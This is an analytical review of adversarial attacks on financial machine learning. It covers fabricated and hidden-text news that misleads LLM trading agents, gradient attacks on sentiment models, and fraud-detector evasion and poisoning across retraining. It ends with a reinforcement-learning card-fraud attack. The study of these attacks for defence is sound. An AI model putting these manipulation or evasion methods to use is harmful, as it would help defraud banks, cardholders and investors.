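In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a trading system that reads news about ten large US companies. A language model first decides which company a headline is about, then gives the headline a sentiment score from −1 (bad news) to 1 (good news). The system averages each company's scores for the day, smooths the daily averages over seven days and combines the result with a price forecast from an LSTM. If the combined score passes a threshold, the system trades when the market next opens. An attacker can make the model misjudge a headline's sentiment or stop it from linking the headline to any company.

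Some newer systems let the language model make the whole trading decision. In Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), the model receives recent prices, technical indicators and news in a single request and replies with an order to buy, sell or hold. Other systems process the text before they score it. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) merges related coverage into one summary, so an altered headline could affect the trade only by changing the summary.

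Text is harder to alter than prices. A trader won't notice a price that is off by 0.02%, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Words are also discrete, like merchant categories, so an attacker can't change them by a small step along the gradient. Researchers have tried rewording text while keeping its meaning, hiding the change from human readers, and inventing plausible news.

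Invented news differs from the other two because a person who believed it might make the same trade. If a false report of fraud leads two models to sell, their only shared weakness may be that they treat input text as true.

### Text tailored to one model

*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) attacked three models that predict share prices from tweets. Nobody can edit another person's tweet, so the attacker posts a quote tweet with a word or two changed, and the model reads it along with the original. Changing one word caused an additional 32% loss in a simulated portfolio. In IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, Dakuo Wang said that "you don't need access to an investor's model or data". An attacker can post the tweet without that access, but finding the right word is harder, and the 2022 paper left black-box attacks to later research.

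*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stronger method called ChameleonAttack, which adds a short passage to financial text to push the model towards a chosen wrong answer. Trying every combination of words would take far too long, so the attack represents each position in the passage as a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary. The weights can change gradually, which lets the attack follow the model's gradient.

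The best mixture must do at least as well as the best real passage, because every real passage is also a mixture with all the weight on one word per position. The difficulty is turning the mixture back into words without losing the effect. ChameleonAttack does this by gradually reducing the number of candidate words:

candidates kept at each position = e^(number of tokens in the target answer that the model still gets wrong)

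Here e is about 2.718, and a token is a word or part of a word. The attack keeps about 20 candidates when three tokens are still wrong and one when none are, so it ends with a real sequence of words. That sequence usually reads like nonsense, so a second language model rewrites it as natural prose.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on four models. BERT and RoBERTa are general language models, while FinBERT and FinGPT are specialised for finance. Although the paper's title refers to stock prediction, the main results are for classifying the sentiment of tweets, forum posts and news. Depending on the dataset and the type of sentiment, the attack's success rate was 88% to 91% for BERT, 85% to 87% for RoBERTa, 91% to 93% for FinBERT and 89% to 92% for FinGPT. The 93.4% success rate in the abstract is the highest of 32 results.

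When a random search replaced the gradient search as a control, success against FinBERT fell from 92.5% to 12.3%, so adding just any fluent passage isn't enough. It is less clear whether the attacks preserved the original meaning. Liu and colleagues had a language model grade how natural the text was, and they measured similarity in meaning by comparing numerical representations of the sentences. These can be close even for "profits rose" and "profits fell", so a high score doesn't show that an investor would still read the news the same way.

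They also attacked three financial agents, each running on three base models. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the attack.

| Agent | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinRobot | 77% → 30% | 89% → 36% | 57% → 19% |
| ForcastLLM | 75% → 27% | 87% → 34% | 53% → 17% |
| Self-Reflective LLM | 81% → 34% | 90% → 38% | 60% → 22% |

In all three agents, Falcon lost the largest share of its correct answers, between 63% and 68%, compared with 58% to 64% for the other two models. The paper treats the fall in accuracy as the attack's success rate, which makes Falcon look the most robust because it had fewer correct answers to lose.

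None of these figures is a transfer rate. ChameleonAttack needs access to the target's internal workings, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation, and they call for research on transfer. Their results show that the method works on many models, but not whether a passage crafted on FinBERT also works on FinGPT, which an attacker without access to the target's internal workings would need to know.

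*Battle of Transformers*, which uses GPT-4o to paraphrase financial sentences, leaves the same gap. *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, by tommijohnsen, appears to describe the same study. It reports that the paraphrases changed FinBERT's answer for 30% of sentences in one dataset and FinGPT's for 22%. On two other datasets, the figures for FinBERT were 54% and 50%. The attack picks paraphrases that GPT-4o rates as close to the original but the target model rates as distant, so each model was tested on paraphrases chosen to fool that particular model.

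*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) tested the same altered text on several models, but prints only three examples. In these, replacing words with synonyms made BERT classify statements about financial distress as positive. ELECTRA, which is trained differently, also got all three wrong, but with only 50% to 53% confidence. DistilBERT got all three right, which is surprising for a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. The researchers selected sentences that fooled at least two of their four models, so these examples can't be used to estimate a transfer rate.

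### The same edits on ten models

Rizvani and colleagues tested two fixed edits on many models. One edit replaced letters in a company's name with lookalikes from another alphabet. The other added negative words that were in a web page's code but invisible to human readers. The researchers chose both edits in advance, without using a surrogate model, and applied them to real headlines from a news vendor.

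The first two columns of figures show how often each model linked a headline to the right company, before and after the letters changed. The last column shows the share of all tested headlines in which the hidden words reversed the sentiment.

| Model | Right company, original headline | Right company, lookalike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% |
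| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| O3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45.0% |
| 4o-mini-high | 94.4% | 35.7% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.4% | 14.1% | 46.0% |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9% | 11.2% | 85.0% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% |

Both edits affected every model, but which models were most affected depended on the edit. GPT-4o-mini was among the worst at recognising the altered names but among the best at resisting the hidden words. The hidden words reversed O3 Pro's answers more than twice as often as O3's, although both models come from the same vendor.

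This kind of transfer happens because people and software see different text, not because the models' gradients are aligned. The result therefore also depends on how a firm prepares its data. Rizvani and colleagues found that one popular tool for collecting news removes hidden text, while three others leave it in. An attack might therefore fool only one of two firms that use the same language model and news site.

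The effect on trading is harder to judge because the researchers ran no control with random changes to the news. The system with FinBERT returned 19.2% over 14 months without an attack. Changing the letters in one company's headlines on a single day lowered the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and the hidden words lowered it by 3.2. These drops seem large for one day's news, especially after seven-day smoothing. One different trade changes the money available for every later trade, so even a random change to the news could alter the final return.

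Wang and Saxena found much smaller effects in a two-month simulation. Their agent started with $10,000, and a single false report raised its final balance by an average of $30 or $125, depending on the type of report. Repeated reports had larger effects, but whether the agent gained or lost depended on what the market did next.

The trading results for the other nine models in Rizvani and colleagues' study have another problem. For all nine, the reported share of days on which the lookalike letters affected trading equals the fall in company-matching accuracy, to the decimal place. One figure is based on days and the other on headlines, so they should not match, and one set may repeat the other. The headline results are therefore better evidence of differences between models than the trading losses.

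### One false report, several trading agents

Wang and Saxena studied an attacker who can only post text in public. Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini and traded 15 US stocks. Reports that the attacker wrote in advance, without querying the agent, changed 62% of its decisions. None of its decisions changed in 150 runs without an attack, so random variation can't explain the result.

The two most effective reports described misconduct by company executives and changed every decision in every run. Removing the named source or the urgency from one of them reduced its success rate from 100% to 0%, although this test covered only one stock and five runs per version. The agent's decisions apparently depended more on signs of credibility than on whether anyone had confirmed the claim.

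The researchers then took 12 reports that had worked especially well on GPT-4o-mini and gave them unchanged to three other models. In one version of the test, each report appeared at the end of the news, labelled as adversarial, and in the other it appeared at the top as an ordinary headline. The table shows the share of all decisions that changed.

| Model | Labelled report | Ordinary headline |
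|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

The reports worked on all four models when presented as ordinary headlines. They worked better on two of the new models than on GPT-4o-mini, even though the researchers had selected them because they worked on GPT-4o-mini. This resembles the order-book experiment, in which fake orders fooled the LSTM more often than they fooled the models used to craft them.

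The ranking of the models is only rough, because the 108 runs behind each percentage are 36 combinations of report and stock, each run three times. If the combinations are independent, each figure has a margin of error of about 16 points. Claude's 0% is also a misleading measure of safety, since real attackers don't label their posts. The label and the position changed together, so the test can't show which one protected Claude.

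Reports naming Apple, Tesla or Amazon changed only 7% of the agent's decisions when the researchers reused them for a different stock. An attacker may therefore be able to use the same text on several models, but has to rewrite it for each company.

### When the vendor replaces the model

A vendor may replace the language model that a firm rents while an attacker's old text is still in circulation. None of these studies ran the same attack before and after a real update to a deployed system. The closest evidence comes from comparing successive models from one vendor.

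Wang and Saxena gave five fixed reports to three OpenAI models. They used five stocks and three runs for each report, all with the label. The table shows the share of decisions that changed.

| Type of report | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False company news (two reports) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Vague negative or positive mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Fake technical indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
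| Several sources that seem to agree | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Average over the five reports | 65% | 44% | 45% |

The attacks succeeded about equally often on GPT-4o and GPT-5, but the reports that worked were quite different. The percentages correspond to 33 of 75 decisions changed with GPT-4o and 34 of 75 with GPT-5. Of the 34, 15 came from the last two types of report, which had never worked on GPT-4o. Even if the remaining successes overlapped as much as possible, only 18 of the original 33 could have recurred, so persistence was at most 55%. A firm that retested only the attacks that had worked on its old model would miss many that work on the new one.

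Some of the difference may come from what each model would have done without the attack. Wang and Saxena count an attack as successful whenever the decision changes. If a model would hold a stock anyway, bad news may not change its decision, so the model looks robust. False news of an executive's arrest did not change GPT-5's decisions on the two stocks it would have held, but it changed 33% to 100% of its decisions on the other three. A few of GPT-5's changes could also be chance, because it runs at a fixed level of randomness and the 150 control runs used GPT-4o-mini.

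Other comparisons show no consistent trend towards safer models. GPT-4.1-mini was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o-mini to Wang and Saxena's false reports. In Rizvani and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 recognised companies with altered names more often than GPT-4o (50% compared with 36%), but the hidden words worked about equally well on both. *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial agents, reports an average success rate of 37.6% against GPT-4o and 27.1% against GPT-5-Mini, but in one of its six scenarios the rate was higher against GPT-5-Mini (34.9% compared with 25.0%). GPT-5-Mini is a smaller model than GPT-5, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a version change either.

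A firm can postpone the problem by pinning its model, that is, staying on one fixed version. *Track or Follow?* (2026) did this for the main news-reading model in its trading system. But pinning gives an attacker more time to reuse adversarial text that works, and the firm still has to switch if the vendor withdraws that version.

To test an update properly, the firm would run both versions on the same news, with and without the attack, and keep its prompt and data processing unchanged. The runs without the attack are essential because the versions may behave differently anyway. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gave three recent models the same market data with and without one unsourced headline, and found that the models reacted differently from one another to price changes even without the headline. The firm would also need to include attacks that had failed on the old version,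 and run the comparison before the vendor withdraws that version.

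## Does an attack survive changing data and retraining?

An attack can survive retraining, and if a bank misses some frauds, training on them can make its next model accept more. The best financial evidence comes from simulated thefts at an Italian bank. The thieves trained their surrogate model on data more than a year old, yet they could keep stealing for up to two months while the bank retrained its detector every week or two. But the experiment didn't include a detector that was never retrained, so we can't tell whether retraining helped the thieves or hindered them.

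### What can change before the next attack

Retraining is only one of the changes that can affect an old attack.

| Change | Example | Effect on an old attack |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting inputs | Before Christmas, more customers buy phones late at night | An unchanged model gives the same payment the same score, but more honest payments now score as high |
| Concept drift | Thieves switch from phones to gift cards | Nothing changes until the bank retrains, after which phones may look safer |
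| Retrained weights | The model relies less on the amount | The same perturbation may lower the score by more or by less, or even raise it |
| Moved threshold | Two investigators fall ill, so the bank checks fewer alerts | A payment with the same score may now get through |
| New features | The bank starts to check which device made the payment | The perturbation leaves the new feature as it was, so it may give the fraud away |
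| Changed customer history | The cardholder buys a €500 flight before the thief pays | The aggregated features differ from those the thief planned for |

The flight adds to the customer's history and may change the attack's result, even though nobody has changed the model. The thief expected the €300 phone to bring the cardholder's weekly average to €66, but with the flight it is €105. This could help the thief by making €300 look less unusual for this customer, or it could make the whole week look suspicious.

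A test that replays stored feature values would miss this. If the model and threshold stay fixed, the same values always produce the same decision, so the attack would appear to persist perfectly no matter what the customers did.

### The linear example after retraining

In the linear example, the target's weights were (1.5, −0.5, −1). Suppose retraining turns them into (1.0, −0.2, −1.2). The surrogate's weights have the signs (+, −, +), so the attack crafted on it now has this effect:

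fall in the target's score = 0.5 × (1.0 + 0.2 − 1.2) = 0

Other attacks fare differently:

| Perturbation (e = 0.5) | Fall in score before retraining | Fall in score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the surrogate | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| FGSM on the surrogate, first two features only | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| FGSM on the surrogate, last two features only | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| FGSM on the old target | 1.50 | 1.20 |

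The old and new weights have a cosine similarity of 0.95, so the model has hardly changed by that measure. The surrogate's attack still fails completely, because the third feature already cancelled half of the benefit from the other two before retraining. An attack built on the old target keeps 80% of its effect. An attack based on a good understanding of the old model will therefore probably survive more retraining than one based on a rough surrogate.

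Retraining can also strengthen an attack. If retraining had changed only the third weight, from −1 to −0.5, the surrogate's attack would have lowered the score by 0.75. In a real system, the unaltered payment's score and the threshold would also change, so a fraudulent payment could get through after retraining even if the perturbation had lost some of its effect.

*Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) gives some idea of how much a fraud model changes from month to month. On simulated card payments, the researchers measured changes in how much each feature contributed to the scores of frauds, using a distance that is zero if the features matter in exactly the same proportions. The average distance was 0.057 for a fixed model and 0.074 for one retrained every month, so most of the change came from the payments rather than the retraining. With the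 fixed model, the distance for all payments together was only 0.012, so a bank that watched the overall average could miss much larger changes among frauds.

Retraining doesn't necessarily stop a detector from getting worse. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, a study with staff at the bank BGL BNP Paribas, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues write that models that classify transactions tend to degrade after deployment. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked fraud detectors over four successive periods using the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. The best score among retrained models fell from 0.30 to 0.22, while a fixed model's score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The control on unaltered frauds therefore matters even if the bank keeps its model up to date.

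### Loans in calm and volatile markets

The state of the economy might also affect how easily attacks succeed. Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, tested this on Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015. Baviskar measured stress with the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to fluctuate. Periods with a VIX below 15 counted as calm (166,027 loans) and those above 20 as stress (100,976 loans). The study left out the loans in between.

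Each group of loans had its own LightGBM model, which combines many decision trees. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), the simpler method on which CAPGD builds. It ran for ten steps and could change each feature by at most 0.1. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a random bad loan as riskier than a random good one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

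| Result on 2,000 test loans | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC without attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUROC under attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Fall in AUROC | 0.0446 | 0.0877 |
| Fall in accuracy | 40.5 points | 38.2 points |
| Rise in expected loss per loan | $334 | $320 |
| Bad loans missed without attack | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Bad loans missed under attack | 2.3% | 5.8% |

AUROC fell 1.97 times as much under stress as in calm markets, which is the basis for the claim that stress nearly doubles the damage. But accuracy and expected loss worsened slightly more in calm markets.

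The rise in missed bad loans was almost three times as large under stress, but this difference is based on very few loans. The attack increased the number missed from about 3 to 8 of the 348 bad loans in the calm-market test set, and from about 6 to 21 of the 364 in the stress test set. Baviskar also reports two stricter thresholds, at which the two periods differed by less than half a percentage point.

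Nearly all the errors under attack were good loans that the model classified as bad. In calm markets, the model misclassified about 800 loans, and only about eight of those were bad loans classified as good. A dishonest applicant would want a bad loan to be classified as good. The errors also explain the rise in expected loss. Baviskar calculates expected loss from the model's predictions, so it rises when the model overestimates the risk of default, even if no more borrowers default.

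A perfect AUROC on real loans is hard to believe. The models that Djilani and colleagues trained on loans from the same platform caught only 60% to 70% of the bad ones. Baviskar attributes the perfect score to how clearly the features separate good loans from bad. A more likely reason is that some features, such as money recovered after a default, recorded what happened after the loan was made. A lender wouldn't have that information when deciding on the application, and an applicant couldn't alter it.

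The attack itself is also questionable. Trees have no useful gradient, so Baviskar estimated one by changing each feature by 0.0001 and checking whether the prediction moved. The prediction would usually stay the same unless the feature's value was very close to one of the tree's thresholds. The attack may therefore have changed only a few features, and the difference between the periods could come from where those thresholds lay. The stress-period model also had 39% fewer loans available, which may also explain its weaker result.

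The VIX measures expected volatility in the stock market, and the United States wasn't in recession in either year. The study is a good reason to test credit models under different conditions, but weak evidence that hardship makes them easier to fool. It doesn't test whether an attack persists, because Baviskar crafted a new attack for each model and never tried the calm-market attack on the stress model.

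### Attacks on a model from a later date

Few financial studies build an attack in one period and use it in another, and even fewer retrain the target in between. Zeng and colleagues criticize earlier surveys for omitting continuous retraining. Nehemya and colleagues found that their price perturbations weakened over six weeks, even though the target models did not change. Carminati and colleagues found that an attacker did about as well with a surrogate trained on bank data from 2012 and 2013 as with one trained on the target's own training data from 2014 and 2015. This suggests that older data alone need not make a surrogate ineffective, at least within one bank.

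Two studies retrained the target during the attack: the poisoning experiment by Paladini and colleagues, and Biarese's 2022–23 master's thesis, *AdvBench*. Both used money transfers from the same Italian bank, so they are hardly independent.

*REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detection, provides a clearer test of persistence. The researchers kept the attack method fixed for three years while updating the detectors with newly labelled programs. The updates helped the detectors keep up with ordinary malware but barely reduced the attack's success, because the new training data contained no attacked programs. A bank's training data, by contrast, would contain attacked payments, labelled correctly only if the bank caught them.

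### How a missed fraud becomes a lesson

Biarese separates evasion from poisoning by the date of the detector's first update. Before that date, a fraud that gets past the detector is only an evasion. If the bank retrains the detector with that fraud labelled as a genuine payment, the fraud also poisons the new model.

Suppose one branch of a decision tree contains ten past transfers of about €300 to new recipients, and six of them were frauds. The tree gives the next such transfer a 60% probability of fraud. A thief can lower that probability just by making more of these transfers without being caught. If five more frauds enter the training data as genuine, the branch will contain six known frauds among 15 transfers, and the probability will fall to 40%.

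An undetected fraud can help the thief even before the bank retrains. It joins the victim's history and raises the averages that the bank compares new transfers with, so the next large transfer looks less unusual. The detectors studied by Paladini and colleagues leave known frauds out of a customer's history, but they can't leave out the ones they missed.

A detector can probably tolerate a few wrong labels. *Facade* (2024) describes a system that looks for employees who misuse their access at Google, and tests it by copying a simulated attack into the training data as normal behaviour. The system still detected the attack with up to four copies, but did worse than chance with 256 or more. Wrong labels may matter sooner in a fraud detector, where a thief can aim all of them at the same few accounts.

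### Two months of simulated thefts

Paladini and colleagues had 583,920 genuine transfers from December 2012 to September 2013 and 470,950 from October 2014 to February 2015. The bank also supplied 627 transfers from the later period with real examples of fraud. The researchers used a procedure that banking experts had validated to add synthetic frauds until frauds made up about 1% of the data.

The thieves' surrogate was an XGBoost model trained on the older transfers. The researchers simulated attacks during the last two months of the data against six detectors trained on the newer transfers. Each simulation had 30 victims, and the published figures average three simulations.

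As in the experiment by Carminati and colleagues, the thieves planned transfers that fitted the victim's habits and sent only those that the surrogate did not flag. If the surrogate flagged one, they lowered the amount and tested it again, giving up once it was too small to be worthwhile. If the bank's detector flagged a transfer, the bank protected that victim from then on. Otherwise, the thieves waited for the bank to retrain on the transfers it had missed, then tried more and larger ones.

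The researchers tried three strategies. The greedy thief planned the steepest increases in the amounts, the conservative thief the gentlest, and the medium thief something in between. They also varied what the thieves knew. The grey-box thief knew the detector's features and how often the bank retrained it. The black-box thief knew neither, but still had a real banking dataset and access to the victims' accounts. The white-box thief again had an exact copy of the detector.

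The table shows the results for the greedy strategy when the bank retrained every two weeks.

| Detector | Victims protected (black-box) | Submitted frauds that got through (black-box) | Stolen (black-box) | Stolen (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 91% | 49% | €65,107 | €347,093 |
| Active learning | 84% | 53% | €62,549 | €279,612 |
| XGBoost | 71% | 70% | €264,530 | €468,046 |
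| Logistic regression | 70% | 73% | €238,913 | €871,092 |
| Neural network | 60% | 78% | €273,443 | €488,120 |
| Support vector machine | 57% | 76% | €349,876 | €1,029,231 |

Across all the black-box and grey-box tests, the detectors protected 53% to 91% of the victims, and the average theft was between €41,995 and €388,342. The paper's summary gives the range as 55% to 91% and describes it as how often the bank detected the attacks, but it is the share of victims protected. A protected victim may still have lost money, because the bank steps in only when it flags a transfer, and it may have missed several before then.

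Between 49% and 83% of the submitted frauds got through. This transfer rate counts only frauds that had already fooled the surrogate model. The surrogate rejected about nine in ten of the planned frauds, so the success rate over all attempts was only about 6% to 13%. The bank never saw the rejected attempts, so they used up only the thief's computing time. In an earlier test, the detectors missed only 6% to 10% of ordinary frauds. Those frauds had different amounts and timings, but the attack still clearly made a difference.

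Knowing the features didn't reliably help the thief. The largest theft against the random forest rose from €65,107 in the black-box tests to €105,473 in the grey-box tests, but against XGBoost it fell from €264,530 to €190,480. In the white-box tests, the thief had a copy of the model to test on and never set off an alert.

### Training the detector on imitation frauds

The defence in this study is a form of adversarial training that starts from real transfers. A thief can imitate a victim's usual amounts and times but sends the money to a different account, often from a different connection. The bank therefore takes random genuine transfers, keeps the amount and time, and replaces details such as the recipient and the IP address. It then recomputes the aggregated features and selects the altered transfers that its current model would accept. At every update, the bank repeats this process,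 labels the selected transfers as fraud and retrains the model on them.

The results varied greatly between detectors. Against greedy black-box thieves, the defence cut XGBoost's losses from €264,530 to zero and the support vector machine's from €349,876 to €30,637. The neural network still lost €151,071, a little over half of what it lost before. Active learning improved least, as its losses fell from €62,549 to €54,517, and against conservative thieves they rose by 32%. The paper's introduction wrongly presents that 32% increase as the defence's smallest reduction in thefts.

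Honest customers would have more of their transfers flagged, because false positives rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. These are relative increases, so a detector that used to flag 5% of genuine transfers would flag between 5.7% and 9.2%. For a bank with 100,000 genuine transfers a day, that means between 700 and 4,200 extra false alarms. A bank would have to weigh the extra false alarms against the money saved, which the researchers don't do.

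Paladini and colleagues compared their defence with two existing ones. Detectors that look for unusual training data did not consistently help, probably because these frauds resemble the victim's ordinary transfers. The researchers could apply adversarial training with FGSM only to the neural network, where it raised the average theft by 13% in the black-box tests but reduced it by 4% in the grey-box tests and 6% in the white-box tests. FGSM alters the features directly, so it may have trained the network to recognise changes that these thieves never make.

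The new defence works mainly by stopping the first fraud against each victim. The researchers warn that it does less once a thief has succeeded, noting that thefts that got past the support vector machine then grew by 204% from week to week, compared with 105% without the defence. But the defence had protected 96% of the victims, leaving only one or two per simulation, so a couple of large transfers could have produced the whole increase.

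The defence also reduced white-box thefts by 18% to 84%, even though the thieves had an exact copy of the improved detector. But the thieves planned transfers the same way throughout, and the researchers leave open how well the defence would work against thieves who change their methods in response.

### Label delay and the update interval

Banks commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, and *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making decisions until the new one is ready. The schedule's effect on an attack depends on the label delay, which is the time the bank takes to learn that payments were frauds. An evasion attack can keep working until the bank has learned this and retrained. If the bank retrains before it learns this, the wrongly labelled payments start to poison the model. More frequent updates should therefore shorten evasion attacks but let wrong labels into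 the model sooner.

Suppose a thief makes a transfer on day 3 and the customer reports it on day 20. At each update, the bank trains its model on all earlier transfers and assumes that unreported ones are genuine.

| | Weekly updates | Updates every two weeks | Updates every four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraud enters the training data as genuine | Day 7 | Day 14 | Never |
| The model learns that it was a fraud | Day 21 | Day 28 | Day 28 |
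| Time with the wrong label in the model | 14 days | 14 days | None |

Weekly updates end the evasion a week earlier, but the wrong label starts to help the thief after only four days. Updating every four weeks avoids the wrong label in this example only because the customer's report happens to arrive before the update. Averaged over all possible theft dates, the wrong label stays in the model for 17 days under every schedule, which is the same as the label delay. Frequent updates let a poisoner benefit sooner and provide more rounds in which to build on that benefit.

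A bank can keep such labels out by waiting longer before it labels a payment genuine because no one has reported it. With the one-month wait that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, this fraud would never enter the data as genuine, but the model would learn from older payments. In the image experiments of *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy always fell as the delay grew, sometimes gradually and sometimes suddenly. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) found that shorter delays usually improved results but made them worse on one stream of data. A bank would have to measure the effect of a longer wait on its own payments.

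The experiment by Paladini and colleagues tests only one side of this trade-off. Its bank learns of a fraud only when its own detector flags it, because customers never report any. Faster retraining therefore can't correct the labels of missed frauds, so weekly updates should favour the thieves. In most tests, however, the researchers found no substantial difference between updating every week and every two weeks.

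The main exception was the neural network under white-box attack. The thieves took between €728,843 and €913,697 with weekly updates, compared with €461,355 to €555,422 with updates every two weeks. This increase fits the prediction, but the other five detectors did not show it, and it could be chance. When the researchers added the detectors for unusual training data, average white-box thefts from the same neural network rose by 38% to 39%. The researchers attribute such swings to the random choice of victims.

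There may have been too little poisoned data for the schedule to matter. In the black-box and grey-box tests, undetected frauds made up 0.011% to 0.024% of all transfers, or about 55 to 115 out of 476,000. The dataset also had more than 4,800 correctly labelled frauds. The bank's training gave extra weight to recent transfers, but a six-month-old transfer still counted 37% as much as a new one. These figures support Lunghi and colleagues' view that a gang would struggle to inject enough payments to affect a bank's model.

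The timing of detections also shows that much of what the study measures is ordinary evasion with an old surrogate. In 34 of the 36 black-box and grey-box results, the detectors made at least half of their detections within the first two weeks, before a bank that retrains every two weeks had retrained once.

The total stolen grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week, but the thieves had planned to send more and larger transfers anyway. To measure the effect of poisoning, the researchers could have run the same attack against a detector that was never retrained and one retrained after removing the missed frauds from its training data. The study shows that thieves can keep stealing from a bank that retrains its detector, but without those comparisons it doesn't show that retraining lets them steal more.

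Lenders face a much longer delay. According to *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a lender may have to wait 6 or 12 months to see whether a borrower defaults. It can avoid wrong labels by leaving recent loans out of the training data. But if it waits 12 months, a new kind of false application could keep working for at least a year, even if it retrains every month.

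## Can an attacker adapt as fast as the system changes?

A thief who learns by trial and error can get past some fraud detectors before the bank retrains them, but only with many stolen cards and quick feedback on which payments worked. In a 2025 simulation, a learning attacker got 80% of its first 300 payments past a neural network while knowing nothing about the cards' histories. A random forest trained on the same data was much harder for the attacker to learn and refused 72% of 4,000 payments. Real card thieves mostly seem to use simpler methods. Visa claims that AI helps them adapt faster, but gives no measurement for payment fraud.

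### What a thief can learn from one payment

The thieves in the Italian bank simulations tested each transfer on a surrogate before sending it. A thief without the data to build a surrogate has to learn from the bank's own responses, which are hard to interpret.

| What the thief sees | Possible reasons |
|---|---|
| The bank declines the payment | A blocking rule or the model found it suspicious, or the card had reached its limit |
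| The bank approves the payment | It passed the first checks, though the model may not have scored it yet |
| The bank blocks the card the next day | An investigator checked an alert, or the cardholder complained |
| The card still works a week later | The payment raised no alert, perhaps only because investigators were busy |

None of these responses shows how close the payment came to the threshold. If the thief made three payments before the bank blocked the card, the block doesn't show which one triggered it.

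The thief learns most from payments that carry an even chance of losing a card. A yes-or-no answer carries the most information, one bit, when both answers are equally likely. If the thief is already 97% sure that the bank will accept a payment, the answer carries only about 0.2 bits on average. The thief must therefore choose whether to use each card on a payment that will probably work or on one that will teach the thief more. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

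### Why attacks that need thousands of queries rarely fit

Card fraud has no separate testing stage because, as Lunghi and colleagues explain in *FRAUD-RLA*, every query is itself an attempted fraud. An attacker trying to fool an image classifier, by contrast, can often submit many altered copies of one picture, study the answers and use only the best copy.

The number of queries grows quickly with the number of features. An attacker who sees the model's scores could estimate their slope by changing one feature at a time. With 28 features and ten steps, that takes 280 queries for a single input. A thief, who sees only a yes or no, would usually need more.

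Lunghi and colleagues (2023) describe several conditions that make this harder at a real bank. Stolen cards cost money, and automatic checks block a card that is used too often. Each card has its own history, so a payment that works on one may fail on another. The bank can also retrain the model before the thief has finished studying it. A thief with few cards and slow feedback can't send queries fast enough for such changes not to matter, though researchers often assume that attackers can.

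Lunghi and colleagues then imagine a thief with unlimited cards. This thief could use each card once, so every block would correspond to a single payment, and finish before the model changed. They consider an unlimited supply unrealistic, but the example shows that more cards would ease most of the other constraints. They leave open how many cards a thief would need to pose a realistic threat.

### Fraud as a reinforcement-learning problem

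*FRAUD-RLA* is an attack for a thief who has no training data and no surrogate. The thief may know how the bank builds its features and roughly what kind of model it uses, but not the model's weights. Lunghi and colleagues set up the problem as follows:

- The state is the complete payment, including the features that the thief can't see.
- The observation is the part the thief knows but can't change.
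- The action is the thief's choice of values for the features under their control.
- The reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if it refuses.

Every payment is a separate episode with a new set of known and unknown features, as if the thief used a different card each time. Refusing a payment also blocks the card.

The attack learns with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over possible payments and draws each attempt from it. A second small network predicts the chance of acceptance. If it predicts 30% and the detector accepts the payment, the result is 0.7 above the prediction, and PPO shifts the distribution towards similar payments. If the detector refuses, the result is 0.3 below the prediction, and PPO shifts the distribution away from them. PPO limits the size of each shift,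 so a few lucky payments can't move the distribution too far. The attack also learns which features should vary together, such as the amount and the type of shop.

The thief can't see the aggregated features, so he or she has to find choices that work whatever values those features have. This is similar to searching for a universal perturbation, except that the thief invents a payment instead of altering an existing one.

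### Success over 4,000 attempts

The researchers used simulated payments from the Fraud Detection Handbook's generator, the 2013 card payments that also appear in *Foe for Fraud*, and three artificial classification problems. They balanced each dataset so that half the examples were frauds. The detector paired either a random forest or a neural network with a rule that refused payments with extreme feature values.

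For comparison, a mimicry attack was also tested. It draws values from a distribution fitted to genuine payments and never learns from the detector's outputs. Unlike *FRAUD-RLA*, it needs a sample of genuine payments, but 1,000 worked about as well as the full training set.

The table shows the share of all attempts that the detector accepted, averaged from the first attempt onwards. The last column gives the best result for mimicry.

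| Data and features under the thief's control | Detector | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all features | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
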